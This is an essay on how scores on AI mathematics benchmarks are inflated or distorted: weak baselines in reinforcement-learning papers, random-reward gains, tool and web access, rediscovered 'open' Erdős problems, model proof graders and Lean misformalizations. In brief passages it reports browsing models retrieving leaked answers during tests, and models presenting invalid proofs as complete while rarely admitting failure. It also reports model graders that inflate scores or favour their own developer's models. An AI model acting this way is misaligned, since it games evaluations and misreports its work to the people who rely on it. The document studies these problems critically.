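Two other training papers put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 63.6% and 64.8%, so the figure of 64.3% does not depend on one team's harness.

A baseline can be unsound even when two teams agree on it. Both found that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 3% of MATH-500, but the version trained to follow instructions solved 57.5%. The base model was probably failing to produce a usable answer, so raising its score from 3% to 12% would have shown very little about its mathematical ability.

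### Twenty-one points from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* caused the most excitement of the seven papers. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward. One run gave each solution a reward of 1 or 0 at random, another rewarded only solutions that matched a wrong answer, and a third rewarded any solution containing a boxed expression. All three raised the MATH-500 score substantially. Random rewards added 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding right answers.

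The same paper also tested the untrained model with different prompts. One consisted of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which has nothing to do with mathematics. Adding each training gain to the baseline makes it possible to put the two sets of results together:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Trained? | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt | no | 49.4% |
| Prompt from *A Sober Look* | no | 61.6% |
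| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training paper | no | 63.2% |
| Response forced to begin "Let's solve this using Python." | no | 64.4% |
| Placeholder text | no | 68.8% |
| Reward for any boxed answer | yes | 63.2% |
| Random reward | yes | 70.8% |
| Reward for wrong answers | yes | 73.5% |
| Reward for right answers | yes | 78.5% |

Training the model with rewards for boxing its answers raised its score to 63.2%, which the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt achieved without training. Training with random rewards scored only two points higher than prompting with placeholder text. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team asked whether the placeholder result was "a feature or a bug".

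Answer format explains some of these differences. The checker could read 78.9% of the responses with the default prompt and 93.1% with the prompt from *A Sober Look*. If every correct answer was readable, the model was right in 63% of the readable responses with the first prompt and 66% with the second, so most of the 12-point difference between their scores came from formatting. But with the placeholder text, the model was right in 82% of the readable responses, so that prompt must also have changed how the model worked on the problems.

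The default prompt was a reasonable choice, since Qwen's developers recommended it. The baseline of 49.4% was accurate for that prompt but badly understated what the model could do without training.

The gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5 when measured from a baseline of 64.3%. Graphcore Research made the same comparison in *Spurious Rewards*, a note on the paper, and observed that correcting the baseline does not account for all of the claimed gain.

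In the comments on the analysis by Chandak and colleagues, one reader objected to this subtraction because the 64.3% and the 70.8% come from different harnesses. A better harness might add 15 points to both models, leaving the gain at 21, or it might help only the starting model. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model in the same setup would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, which does not show that the claims are false. That conclusion seems right from the baselines alone.

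An evaluator could settle whether the gain is real by running the starting and trained models in the same harness, with the best prompt and temperature for each, the same token limit and at least ten seeds. If the trained model then scored about 86%, the gain would be real and the old harness would have understated both scores. If it stayed near 71%, most of the gain would have come from the weak baseline. The Spurious Rewards follow-up post links to released models, so the experiment is possible for at least this paper.

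In an appendix to *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues repeated the training with each prompt, using the same prompt for training and testing. The runs with the default prompt, a short "Math Problem" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but ended at similar scores. The better prompts therefore helped the untrained model much more than the trained one, which supports Chandak and colleagues.

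These runs lasted about 150 steps. By that point in the main experiment, the model trained on right answers had reached 78.2% and the one trained on random rewards 65.0%. If the runs with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended at the same scores, right answers added 15 points and random rewards only 2. After 300 steps, random rewards might have added closer to 8. These estimates are rough because the paper plots the runs without giving their final values, but they suggest that the weak baseline roughly doubled the gain from right answers and inflated the gain from random rewards much more.

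### Why random rewards do anything

Even a gain of a few points needs explaining, since a random reward contains no information about which solutions are right. Updates that make a given solution more likely should, on average, be cancelled out by updates that make it less likely.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops rewarding or penalising a word further once its probability has changed by more than 20%. A word with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, while a word with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. The limit holds back rare choices more than common ones, so the model increasingly favours what it already does most.

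Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the reported gain. Less repetition in the responses may explain some of the rest.

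When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues similarly found that random rewards left the model's score flat under two algorithms without the clipping bias. Under GRPO, random rewards raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. Shao and colleagues had reported consistent gains across seeds, so the two teams disagree about how reliable the effect is.

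Memorised test problems may also have contributed. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which was released after the models, no reward except the one based on correct answers added more than 4.5. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem's text. It still correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025. Some MATH-500 problems can be solved from an incomplete statement, but 58% is hard to explain unless the model had seen many of the problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the random-reward results mainly to this contamination.

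Wu and colleagues disagreed in a paper that later appeared at ICLR 2026. They found that random rewards helped when a model could already solve many of the problems within several attempts, whether or not it had seen them before. On a set of made-up arithmetic operations with no sign of contamination, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%. Random rewards lowered the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was weaker at mathematics, from 32.5% to 26.8%.

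This is good evidence that contamination is not necessary for the effect. But the mathematical results in *Mirage or Method?* also have a weak baseline. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH-500, which is 7 points below the score Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model with no additional training.

Shao and colleagues have since become more cautious. Their June 2025 abstract said that random rewards could "elicit strong mathematical reasoning". The February 2026 revision keeps that claim but adds that, on Qwen models, random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper's summary for the ICML 2026 conference recommends running random rewards as a control. A new training method that does no better than random rewards has probably not taught the model much.

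### Extra attempts and fewer blanks

Giving the trained model more attempts can also put the baseline at a disadvantage. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model but allow the starting model only one attempt, or far fewer than the trained model gets.

They also describe "attempt inflation", in which training makes a model answer questions it would previously have left blank. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a model of the same size and family trained with reinforcement learning left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). If a benchmark counts a blank as a wrong answer, the second model can score higher just by guessing more.

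Tu and colleagues did not test this on mathematics, where the size of the effect would depend on the type of question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess almost never succeeds, unlike on a multiple-choice test.

### Gains that survived

Several training methods still produced clear gains when Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model before and after training in their own setup:

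| Training method | Starting model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% to 76.9% | 20.7% to 22.7% | 8.7% to 10.7% |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% to 76.5% | 20.7% to 30.7% | 8.7% to 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3% to 79.4% | 20.7% to 28.0% | 8.7% to 8.8% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% to 83.9% | 3.3% to 19.7% | 0.0% to 15.7% |
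| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 84.9% to 87.8% | 28.7% to 37.0% | 22.3% to 30.3% |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.1% to 88.3% | 12.3% to 30.5% | 7.3% to 26.0% |

The first five methods use reinforcement learning. OpenThinker instead trains the model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. This kind of training gave the most consistent gains in the study.

The three methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B added 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, far more than the variation between runs. *Spurious Rewards* estimated a similar gain of 15 points from rewarding right answers. But none of the three methods improved scores much on AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost one on AIME 2025, which suggests either that it had overfitted to older problems or that the model had memorised some of them. Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR improved on both contests and are much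 better evidence of progress.

Because Qwen's own Instruct models usually scored higher than the models in these papers, Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that ordinary instruction tuning beat reinforcement learning. But according to Shao and colleagues, the Qwen Instruct models had been through reinforcement learning too. The result shows that the Qwen team's full training recipe was better than most of the published methods, but not which part of the recipe was responsible.

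The strongest sign that rewarding right answers can teach a model something new comes from logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set of puzzles called SynLogic, where it initially scored 1.5%. Rewarding right answers raised the score to 42.6%. In two control runs, rewarding the correct format left the score at 1.5% and random rewards raised it to 10.2%, so neither formatting nor the bias in the algorithm can account for most of the gain.

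In mathematics, some of the surviving gains came from greater reliability. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 0.2 with ten. The training had mostly taught it to solve on the first attempt what it could already solve within ten, which is useful to anyone who wants a single answer. S1.1-7B, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, increased its lead from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. Tu and colleagues cite work in which much longer reinforcement learning produced solutions that the starting model did not reach through repeated sampling, so the DeepScaleR result may not hold for larger training runs.

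## Code execution and web search, 2025 to 2026

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to make up the output of its Python programs. Many evaluations now let models run the code they write, and some also let them search the web. Either tool can raise a score by many points without any change to the model, and it also changes what a correct answer shows about the model's ability.

### One counting problem, solved twice

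A Python tool lets a model do exact arithmetic, so a multiplication error no longer ruins an otherwise sound solution. The model can also use it to check every case of a finite problem, or to test a guess on small examples before relying on it.

Suppose a contest asks how many subsets of {1, 2, …, 12} contain no two consecutive numbers. Let a(n) be the count for the first n numbers. If a valid subset leaves out n, it can be any valid subset of the first n−1 numbers. If it includes n, it must leave out n−1, so the rest can be any valid subset of the first n−2. So a(n) = a(n−1) + a(n−2). Since a(1) = 2 and a(2) = 3, the next values are 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144, 233 and a(12) = 377.

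A model with Python can skip this argument:

```
count = 0
for s in range(2**12):
    if s & (s >> 1) == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

Each number from 0 to 4,095, written in binary, stands for one subset, with a 1 for every member. The third line checks that no two 1s are adjacent. The program prints 377 almost instantly.

Without tools, a model that answers 377 has probably found or remembered the recurrence, since it's easy to make mistakes when listing 377 subsets by hand. With Python, the same answer shows that the model understood the question and translated it into correct code. That takes real skill, but no computer can check all 2²⁰⁰ subsets of a set of 200 numbers, while the recurrence needs only about 200 additions.

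A model can also find the answer for 200 numbers without proving anything. It runs the program for small sets, gets 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, guesses the rule and extrapolates. A checker that reads only the final answer gives all of these solutions the same mark.

### AIME with and without Python

OpenAI (2025), announcing o3 and o4-mini in April, reported their AIME 2025 scores with a Python interpreter. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) listed scores for the same two models without tools:

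| Model | No tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | not listed |

OpenAI wrote in April that a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier, and that the Python results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". Comparing GPT-5's score without tools to o4-mini's score with Python would make GPT-5 look five points worse at mathematics than a smaller and older model. The August table labels every mathematics row either "no tools" or "with python tool only", which makes the difference in conditions harder to miss.

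The two announcements are four months apart, so the gaps in the table may include other changes. A cleaner comparison appears in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives scores for the same models with and without tools at three levels of reasoning effort. These are the AIME 2025 results for the larger model:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
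| No tools | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| With tools | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| Share of errors removed | 45% | 58% | 72% |

The gain from tools shrinks from 22.5 points to 5.4 as effort rises, but only because fewer errors remain to be fixed. Longer thinking also gives some of the same benefit as tools. Going from low to medium effort without tools added more than adding tools at low effort. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, tools never added more than a point to the larger model's score. So there is no standard amount that a reader could subtract from a score obtained with Python.

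### Harder problems

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition problems, mainly from olympiad collections. The paper used a language model to select problems for which Python would help but not be enough on its own.

| Model | No tools | With Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
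| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 |

The changes of 2.4 points or less could be chance, but the larger ones change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini are level without tools but 19 points apart with them. Claude Opus 4 is slightly behind GPT-4.1-mini without tools and 12 points ahead with them. Giving every model the same interpreter is fair in one sense, but it favours models that have learned to use one, and OpenAI had trained o4-mini specifically to decide when to call tools.

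Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also examined how the models reached their correct answers. Solutions with Python more often replaced a derivation with a search through cases. A manual check of the 70 or so most suspicious solutions found this substitution in just over half, but because the sample was selected this way, it doesn't show how common the substitution is overall. Their other evidence is mixed. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5's solutions without tools were preferred to those with tools in 56% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4's solutions with tools were preferred in 59%.

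Python may matter less for some newer systems. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think. They found that Python only marginally reduced the agent's computational errors, and suggest that Gemini already calculates well. Web search made a much bigger difference, but only after they had trained the model extensively to use it. The model then largely stopped inventing papers, although it still sometimes cited a real paper for a result it did not contain.

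### Deep Think, entered by hand

An evaluator can hold tools constant only if the model's developer allows it. In 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think only through its Gemini app, where the model had built-in code execution and web search. Google commissioned an evaluation of the model from Epoch AI, which kept editorial control. Four people pasted all 350 FrontierMath problems into the app over several days, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

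Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. Epoch AI cautioned that the results were not completely comparable with its usual API runs. Deep Think had a single turn in the chat, with Google's tools and any limits the app placed on them, instead of Epoch AI's own harness.

The marking differed too. Epoch AI had asked for each answer as a Python function. In nine cases Deep Think had clearly found the right answer but returned it in a faulty form, for example with the wrong function name, and Epoch AI gave credit for all nine. Without that credit, the scores would have been about 26% and 8%. The decision was reasonable because the format existed only for Epoch AI's convenience. The evaluators also retried up to ten times when the app gave no response, but they stopped at the first response, so they never retried a wrong answer.

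The record is hard to interpret because Deep Think's four-point lead over GPT-5 could have come from the model, its web access, its computing budget or the more lenient marking. GPT-5 also matched Deep Think's score when run with a larger token limit.

Web access is less of a threat on FrontierMath than on most benchmarks, because nearly all the answers are private. But a search can still turn up the key step. One public sample problem depends on a formula that a mathematician published in 2020. Deep Think sometimes stated the formula without deriving it and cited the wrong paper as its source. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI also reports that one contributor believed a formula behind his problem appeared nowhere in the literature, but an AI model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

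A model with web access does not necessarily use it. Epoch AI gave Deep Think a 2024 olympiad problem containing "aquaesulian", a word invented for that problem. A search for the word would have led straight to the problem, but Deep Think failed in all ten attempts and apparently never searched for it.

### What a search can turn up

On public benchmarks, a model that can browse may find the question with its answer, the whole dataset with its answer key, or the paper the question was based on. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its April 2025 announcement that its browsing models had sometimes found exact answers to test questions, for instance in blog posts that quoted sample problems. It blocked the websites where it had seen this happen and had a second model read every attempt. It marked an attempt wrong if the browsing model had used a page whose main purpose was to answer that specific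 question. A scholarly paper that happened to contain the answer was acceptable.

That line is sensible for ordinary questions but less helpful in research mathematics, where the scholarly paper may contain the answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that builds new questions every month from recent mathematics papers. Models can run Python and the algebra system SageMath but cannot use the internet, since a search could lead to the source paper. Another benchmark, OEIS Open, provides an offline archive of papers instead.

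Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents find leaked material during a test. They used medical, biological and chemical questions, so their rates do not transfer to mathematics, but mathematics questions can leak in the same ways. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Agents that had found an answer were right more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set.

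Their headline estimate is that leaks raise scores by up to 4%. This comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 where no search result pointed to a benchmark or exam site, a difference that matches the estimate. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may also differ in difficulty. In the same comparison on MedQA and MedMCQA, scores were instead lower where such sites had appeared.

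The count of retrieved answers is firmer evidence. Tongyi found the answers to three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most. Turning search on raised its score by more than nine points, so most of that gain came from legitimate reading unless the detector missed many leaks. On MedMCQA, copied answers could explain far more. The inflation from web access depends mainly on how long the questions have been public and how widely people have copied them.

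### Open problems that somebody had already solved

Leaked answers can also affect tests on open problems, which supposedly have none. Since 2023, Thomas Bloom has collected the problems and conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105, of which 685 were "open". In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that an "open" problem may already have been solved, because the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

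A system that searches better can appear to solve an "open" problem without proving anything, because the solution may already be published. In October 2025, GPT-5 was claimed to have solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in the literature. Finding them was useful, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems. Sawhney and Sellke also reported partial results from existing papers on ten further problems.

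Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, kept solving and finding apart. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, with its web access, on all 700 problems then marked open, and mathematicians checked the results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Responses that Aletheia's own verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Responses that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
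| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |

The other 50 technically correct responses answered questions that Erdős had not meant to ask, often trivial ones. Usually Aletheia had misinterpreted a term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In other cases the problem was misstated, either on the site or by Erdős himself. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that had been copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the statement in the paper was wrong.

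The 13 meaningful results were of four kinds:

- Two were complete solutions that appeared to be new.
- Three were apparently new solutions to one part of a problem.
- Three were solutions that Aletheia had worked out but that people later found in the literature.
- Five were existing solutions that Aletheia had located.

Aletheia's success rate on the 700 problems ranged from 0.3%, counting only the two complete new solutions, to 9%, counting everything technically correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, objects to treating even the middle figure, 13 out of 700, as a rate of successful proof. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

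Feng and colleagues found that checking the literature took longer than checking the mathematics. They had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the count had fallen to five by the time they published at the end of January. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which the team released less than two weeks later, claimed four. Further literature searches can only lower such a count, so early counts of new results are likely to be too high.

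The three rediscoveries are the hardest to interpret. There was no sign in Aletheia's logs that it had copied the published solutions during the run, but Gemini could have learned them in training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three, problem 397, was nearly identical to a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answer to another, problem 1089, appeared in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. A model may well have seen the olympiad question many times, but it seems less likely to have remembered the remark.

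The team's experts thought that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that the right specialist could easily have solved any of the problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly reports that some of the problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs in January already had published solutions, and that others were open but minor. Later results were stronger. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Each came with a computer-checked proof, though a proof that passes such a check may still turn out not to be new.

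Benchmarks of open problems need the same upkeep. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) separates open problems from solved ones whose solutions models can try to rediscover. Its latest revision moved four problems to the solved group because they had been settled during 2026, and dropped another whose answer was already in the literature. If the four had stayed in the open group, a model with web access could have scored on them by looking up the results.

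### The case for tools

Dekoninck and colleagues said they added tools to MathArena's final-answer questions in August 2026 because mathematicians use computers and read papers, and few would choose to work under a test's ban on both. Finding a forgotten proof is also valuable because it can save somebody months of work on a problem that is already solved, and specialists who would recognise the old result have little time to look for it.

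The objection is that finding a proof and inventing one are different abilities. A system that locates a remark from 1981 has done something useful, but this doesn't show how it would do on a problem nobody has written about. The rule that search procedures should use only what would be available for a problem whose answer nobody knows also applies here. It allows running Python and looking up theorems, but it allows looking up the answer only in a test of literature search.

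In practice this favours what MathArena does, which is to allow computation and block the web. It runs each company's model in that company's own coding software, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and states the same tool access for all of them. These are the scores of three recent models on questions with a final answer:

| Model, with local computation and no internet | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
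|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |

Each month has only about 50 questions, so the order of the second and third models is uncertain. But none of the three could have looked up the source papers during the test.

Comparisons with earlier MathArena results need more care because models answered these questions without tools until an August 2026 update, which also made the questions harder. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that the best model's overall performance rose from just under 20% for GPT-5 to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year. They used a statistical model to fill in results for questions a model had never attempted, and GPT-5's earlier runs on the final-answer questions had no tools. Python may therefore account for some of the rise, but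 almost certainly not most of it, since the largest effect of tools in the controlled comparisons above was 22.5 points and GPT-5 gained only 4.4 points from Python on olympiad problems.

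## Checking proofs instead of final answers, 2025 to 2026

One problem at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asked for every positive integer k, with proof, such that

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive integers n. With n = 2 this is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. Trying k = 2 and k = 4 with a few values of n suggests that every even k works, which is correct. A final-answer checker would give full marks at this point, although nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that even k work for every n.

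In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave that olympiad's six problems to eleven reasoning models, four times each. Two experts with olympiad experience marked the proofs for each problem. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. OpenAI had reported a score of 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, which averaged 0.9 points on the olympiad.

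The models often labeled essential steps trivial, or generalized a pattern from small cases without proving it. One model, QwQ, correctly found that all even k satisfy the condition above, but boxed only 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards boxed answers.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured the gap between correct answers and valid proofs on problems that have a final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the right answer about equally often, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

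Models have since become very good at olympiad proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues, who run MathArena, report that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on USAMO 2026, while the best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just under 5% on that year's contest. The problems and the grading method changed between the two years, but those changes could not explain a 93-point gap. At the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, the official graders gave a DeepSeek system 86%, which would place it among the top three human contestants.

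Some models have also become much better at admitting failure. In the 2025 corpus, the model admitted that it could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark tests models by having them try to prove claims that recent papers have refuted, so any claimed proof must be wrong. On the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. No open model has yet scored higher than a model would by always saying it could not find a proof.

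### Grading written proofs

Expert grading is slow and expensive. First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished results from mathematicians' research, used 30 referees for 39 submissions in its second round, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes two days of intensive review at Harvard. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Borderline cases left the final scores slightly uncertain.

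Experts also sometimes disagree. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had marked. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1−p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement implies that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs.

GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, and on 90.8% with a majority vote over five gradings. Since the human verdicts contain errors too, GPT-5's own error rate for a single grading is about 6% under the same independence assumption, close to the human rate. Other models did much worse. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so GPT-4.1, at 61.4%, was less accurate than a grader that rejected every proof, which would have scored 64%. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs graded them less accurately than they graded other models' proofs.

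Petrov and colleagues tried three older model graders on their 2025 olympiad solutions. As with final answers, accepting wrong work inflated weak models' scores most. These are average points out of 42:

| Model | Experts | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
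| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini ranked QwQ first among all eleven models and gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. The grades from o4-mini were closest to the experts', but it favoured OpenAI's models, awarding them 41.3% more points.

For USAMO 2026, MathArena used a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge had a detailed marking scheme and could run code. If their marks for a solution were close, MathArena took the lowest. Otherwise each judge marked the solution again after seeing all three assessments, and MathArena took the lowest new mark. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions scored 46.4% from the jury and 47.0% after the final human review. With only one judge, they would have scored 66.1% from Gemini, 58.9% from Claude itself and 47.0% from GPT-5.4.

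This agreement is encouraging, but the human reviewers were not fully independent of the jury. They could read its explanations, and on the two geometry problems they assumed that it had found every relevant issue. The marking schemes also needed a lot of human work. Gemini wrote the first drafts, which were too poor to use for several problems, and small faults in the schemes' wording often misled the judges.

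### What Lean checks

A grader doesn't need to follow the argument of a proof written in Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that Lean's compiler works through a proof step by step, tracks what remains to be shown, and accepts the proof when nothing remains. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing argument, the file still compiles, but the theorem is unproved.

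Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot tell whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Here are two attempts to state the twin prime conjecture, one of the best-known problems in number theory:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The first line means that for every n there is a number p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime. The second differs by one symbol and means that for every n there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = 0 proves the second statement, because 0 is never greater than n and so the "if" condition is never met. Lean would rightly accept this one-line proof, although it shows nothing about twin primes.

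A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Lean experts re-examine two widely used sets of competition problems. They found about 15 misformalizations among the 244 problems of miniF2F and about 20 among the 149 of FIMO. The most common kind involved maximum and minimum values. For example, a proof that the minimum of x² + 1 is 1 must show that the expression is never below 1 and that it reaches 1. If the formal statement leaves out the second part, a wrong answer such as 0 passes, because x² + 1 is also never below 0.

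Evaluators can catch some of these errors automatically. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 open conjectures about integer sequences into Lean. Before their agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. People then reviewed the 44 conjectures the agent resolved and found no misformalizations.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) turned the same 492 conjectures into a benchmark without further review, and expects that at least some are misformalized. Such errors tend to make a conjecture easier to solve, but probably don't help one model more than another. That is a reasonable defence of comparisons between models, though the share of conjectures solved could still be too high.

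Formal tests can also understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a sample of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best open formal prover solved less than 19% of the full set. The difference between finding a proof and writing it in Lean can still change rankings. GPT-6.1 Sol leads on MathArena's final-answer questions, but on ArXivLean, which asks for Lean proofs of recent research results, it scored 35.8% in September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus benefits from being better at coding. These scores also depend on a reviewer keeping only results that look feasible to prove in Lean, and without that step models score close to zero.

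### When the statement contains the answer

A contestant might have to find the integral of 1/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1. In many formal benchmarks, the system instead has to prove that the integral equals π/4, so it is given the answer. Liu and colleagues call this Easy Mode. In Hard Mode, the formal statement leaves gaps for both the value and the proof, and the system must fill in the value before proving that it is correct.

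They tested a specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 attempts per problem. In the last column, the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B first worked out the answer in ordinary language and wrote it into the statement for the prover:

| Problems solved | Answer supplied | Answer withheld | Answer withheld, GPT-OSS-120B finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244) | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 43 | 23 | 36 |
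| CombiBench (100) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| FIMO (149) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The comparison is not exact, because the researchers also repaired faulty miniF2F and FIMO statements for Hard Mode. In addition, many problems ask only for a proof, so they have no answer to withhold. These account for 33 of the 201 miniF2F problems solved with GPT-OSS-120B's help. If the prover alone also solved about 33 of them, it solved only about 24 problems with a withheld answer, compared with 168 when GPT-OSS-120B helped.

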